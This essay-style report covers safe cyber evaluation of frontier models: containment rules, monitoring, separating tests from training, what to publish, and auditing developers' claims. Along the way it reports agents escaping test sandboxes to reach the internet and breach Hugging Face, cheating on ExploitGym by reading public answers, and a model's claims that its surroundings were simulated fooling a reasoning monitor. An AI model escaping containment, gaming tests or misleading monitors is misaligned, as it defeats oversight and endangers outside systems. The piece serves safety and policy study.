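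Very hard tasks seem to make accidents more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At AISI, errors in some prompts led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Testers need hard tasks because the best models soon solve nearly all the easier ones, so the tests that best measure a strong model may also be the most dangerous to run.

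### What the testers changed

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models from July 23, and briefly paused internal ones too. By the end of August it had resumed both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to follow these rules when they test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

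- Run the test in a hardened environment, by default without internet access, and check the configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision, to find weaknesses in the environment.
- Confirm that each challenge has a solution.
- State in every prompt what the model may and may not do.
- Monitor the run as it happens and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

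Anthropic also wants prompts to give instructions instead of making claims, such as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access." If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies but the claim is false, and a model that finds a working connection may then wonder whether anything it can reach is real.

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's monitors of written reasoning, by contrast, would have missed the incident with the malicious package, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's live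 blocking monitors caught the same behaviour reliably. Testers should therefore monitor a model's actions as well as its written reasoning.

AISI is adding live monitoring and finer control over network access, and its staff must now justify that access for each test. It admits that it once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

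OpenAI reports that these protections have caused significant expense and delays to its research. A model without internet access also can't look up a known flaw or download a tool as an attacker would, so its score may understate what it can do. Testers can supply common tools in advance, but they have to guess which ones the model will need. Anthropic still allows internet access for some tests, if the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond the test's limits. This seems a sensible compromise, although its safety depends heavily on that monitoring.

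### Keeping tests out of training

A safe test can still help improve the next model if developers treat its score as a goal, use it to choose between versions of the model, or train on its tasks. Developers can limit this in several ways, most of which take less work than containing the model.

One method is to use a held-out test, whose tasks are kept out of training data and away from the people who shape training. Anthropic used one such test, Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, on Opus 5. Irregular studies real attacks, works out the decisions the attackers faced, and builds new simulated networks around similar decisions, including simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive. It keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn them. Such tests take a lot of work to build (UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy), and they may soon be too easy for new models.

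Running a private test on a hosted model also sends every task to the developer's servers. The tester then needs the developer to keep those records out of training, or needs a copy of the model to run elsewhere. A held-out test keeps memorized answers from inflating the score, but a developer can still improve the capability by training on similar tasks.

A developer can also separate the people who test models from the people who train them. If the training team can't see the tasks or scores, it can't train models on the tasks or treat the scores as targets. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team works on cyber tests, but having a separately named team doesn't show that its tasks and results are kept from the training staff. Staff who change teams also take what they know with them, as when Anthropic temporarily moved some researchers from training to safeguards and security in spring 2026.

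Separating teams can leave leaders without the safety information they need, as the accident at OpenAI shows. In late May, one of the company's teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was, and cyber tests resumed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or did not act on. A developer that separates its teams should therefore restrict access to tasks and scores but share reports of dangerous behaviour freely.

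A developer can keep cyber scores from influencing which version of a model it releases by reading them only after choosing the version. This takes almost no extra work, but no large developer seems to have publicly promised to do it. But a dangerous model needs stronger protection during development, so someone has to test it early. Anthropic's incident in January involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which shows that the company runs cyber tests before a model is finished.

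A separate group could read the early scores and tell the training team only whether any version had crossed a threshold. If at least one of ten candidates had, the developer would know that it must protect all ten, but it couldn't use the result to pick the one that is best at attacking.

Developers can train models on cyber tasks without meaning to, so reviewing the training data is the most direct way to check that they haven't. Anthropic automatically reviews the practice environments it uses for reinforcement learning, but by spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

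A company can sincerely believe that it keeps something out of training and be mistaken. Anthropic was not looking for cyber tasks in this review, but it found that some runs had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning, which it works hard to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its real reasons. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings about faulty environments.

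A review for cyber tasks would also need to define what counts as one. Capture-the-flag challenges clearly count and ordinary bug fixes don't, but many tasks fall in between, such as finding an input that crashes a program. A developer could exclude every task that rewards a model for gaining unauthorised access or triggering a security flaw, and publish how it treats borderline cases. A broad definition would remove some useful programming practice, but a narrow one would exclude so few tasks that the promise would mean almost nothing.

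### Outside testers and fixed thresholds

Testing by governments and outside firms reduces the need to trust the developer. If the tester keeps the tasks private and is free to publish, the developer can't train its models on them or hide an embarrassing result. UK AISI, CAISI and Irregular already do such testing, although the developer usually decides who gets access before release and on what terms.

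When third parties run the tests, more organisations hold a dangerous model with its safeguards off, and each has to contain it. Anthropic says its security drive in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those by third parties. Attackers also target testers. METR reports that in March someone stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. It also reports that attackers probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards could have been much more serious.

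A company that sets its thresholds and responses in advance will find it harder to dismiss a bad result. But developers will have to revise their thresholds because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, an advanced capability today may become ordinary defensive practice later. Each time they do, they could raise a threshold so that their next model doesn't cross it.

The same idea could make the tests safer. OpenAI has such a rule for its most severe alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. AISI could have decided in advance to end open internet access for stronger models once a model reached a certain score on its ranges. It would then have had to reconsider the risk before July, even if no one had thought to.

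### What to publish

A developer that has tested a model can publish the whole test, only the scores, or only whether the model crossed a threshold.

Publishing the whole test lets other people repeat it and find mistakes. Cheng and colleagues argue that misjudging models has increasingly serious consequences and that the field needs good public benchmarks. Anthropic followed this advice with SCONE-bench, its test of theft from smart contracts, releasing the data and the harness (the software that runs the test). The tasks came from a public collection of past attacks, so the release revealed little new about them. But it gave anyone who wants to train a model a ready-made set of targets with a scoring rule.

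Publishing a test can also spoil it. During the accident at OpenAI, some agents read ExploitGym's public paper and code once they were online, and most of the agents had obtained correct answers by cheating. A test's designers can withhold the parts that reveal answers, but outsiders need some of that material to check how the scoring works.

CyScenarioBench avoids this problem because Irregular does not release its tasks. But this means outsiders have to trust Irregular that the tasks are realistic and the scoring is fair. Irregular acknowledges some weaknesses, including that its instruments may miss subtle errors that build up over a long attack. An independent researcher with access to the tasks might find others.

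Some options fall between these two. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran its own models and gave the results and full transcripts to the benchmark's designers, who verified them. The public got externally checked scores, and the designers did not need access to the unreleased Mythos Preview. A private benchmark could work the same way, with a few outside experts reviewing the tasks and transcripts under a confidentiality agreement.

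A tester could also keep a test private until the best models have saturated it, then release it. This would protect the scores while the test is useful and let others check the results later. It would do less to prevent others from training models on the tasks, because weaker models can learn a lot from tasks that the best ones find easy.

Whether to publish scores depends on who will use them. Defenders can plan better if they know that a model builds browser exploits but struggles with industrial networks than if they know only that it has crossed a risk threshold. Rivals also learn more from scores. A reasonable default for a developer that doesn't intend to improve these capabilities is to publish scores for broad abilities, describe in general terms what the model still can't do, and share the detailed reasons for its failures only with governments and affected companies. If even the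 scores would help an attacker choose a method, it is easier to justify publishing only whether the model crossed the threshold, but an outside tester should confirm the result.

### An audit of attack tools

Academic researchers face the same choices when they build tools for attack. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito examined how 54 papers that introduced autonomous offensive agents dealt with the danger. In June 2026, they searched a large publication database and kept 35 of 215 results, then added 19 of the papers that cited two early works in the field. They left out benchmarks and studies that only measured capability.

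They scored each paper on eleven points, drawn from the Menlo Report and the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. Happe did the first scoring, two AI models scored the papers separately as a check, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

| What the paper reported | Papers (of 54) |
|---|---|
| At least one protection for the experiment, such as an isolated network | 49 (91%) |
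| More than one such protection | 18 (33%) |
| The danger that someone could misuse the tool | 31 (57%) |
| A concrete step to limit misuse | 8 (15%) |
| Release of the code or the attack prompts | 27 (50%) |
| Getting round a model's safeguards | 9 (17%) |
| Telling the model's developer about this | 0 |

Nearly four times as many papers mentioned the danger of misuse as took a concrete step against it, such as restricting access to the tool or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Researchers who released code or prompts were more likely to mention misuse than those who did not (70% compared with 44%), so lack of awareness can't explain most of the releases.

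The ratio depends on a strict standard for what counts as a step to limit the danger. Many papers didn't say whether their code was available, and some researchers may have withheld it for safety. On Happe and Cito's most generous count, which includes unexplained withholding and general security advice, 38 papers limited the danger and 52 recognised it. The audit also covers only what the papers reported, so it may have missed researchers who warned a company privately.

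Most of the papers predate the new conference rules. USENIX Security, for example, now requires researchers to describe how they reduce possible harms or to list the harms that remain. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will be enough, because researchers can satisfy most of them by writing about the danger. A rule requiring researchers to report what they had withheld and whom they had warned would be harder to satisfy that way.

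Developers could make the same mistake in their own tests, which are outside the scope of the audit. A sealed test environment protects other people from the model during the test, but it doesn't control what happens to the tasks, tools and results afterwards.

### Checking a claim of abstention

Outsiders can currently do very little to verify a developer's claim that it did not train on cyber tasks. They can compare the developer's statements with one another and look for a rise in cyber skill that general progress doesn't explain. They can also check whether a model reproduces the solutions to old challenges, although it may have learned these from ordinary text. Contradiction by employees would be strong evidence against the claim, but their silence is weak evidence that it is true.

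Better evidence would require access to the company's records, and which records depends on what the claim means.

| What the developer might mean | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| It did not reward the model for completing attacks | A complete list of training environments, and logs showing which runs used them |
| It kept accounts of attacks out of the training text | The ability to search that text, and an agreed definition of such accounts |
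| It did not choose a version for its cyber score | Records of who saw the scores, and when |
| Nobody set out to raise the capability | Internal plans and confidential interviews with staff |

Reading a random sample of the training tasks would not be enough. If a share f of the tasks involves attacks, the chance that a sample of n tasks contains none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, an auditor needs this to be 5% or less:

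n ≈ 3 ÷ f

Zhuo and colleagues noticeably improved their models with 486 records of successful attempts. If a developer hid that many among a million other tasks, f would be about 0.05% and the auditor would have to read around 6,200 tasks to probably find one. If the developer hid only 33, as many as Wei and colleagues used, the auditor would have to read about 91,000. A few hundred records might have less effect in such a large mixture than they did alone, but the auditor couldn't assume so.

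Automatic search can cover far more. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. An auditor could search training tasks in a similar way. But Anthropic's first search had missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts. An auditor would need to confirm that the list of training runs is complete, perhaps by comparing it with records of the company's computing use.

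Outside investigators have recently gained more access, though mainly to study misbehaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from any removals they note. However, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That period excluded the warnings in May. An auditor of training would have the same problem if the company chose which months the auditor could examine.

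The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Anthropic agreed to wider terms than OpenAI had, letting METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks.

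In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR researchers the same access as its employees. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the step but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is probably right about auditing the whole company, but six people with good search tools might be able to check one claim about one model if Anthropic gave them the complete list of training environments and defined in advance what it counts as a cyber task.
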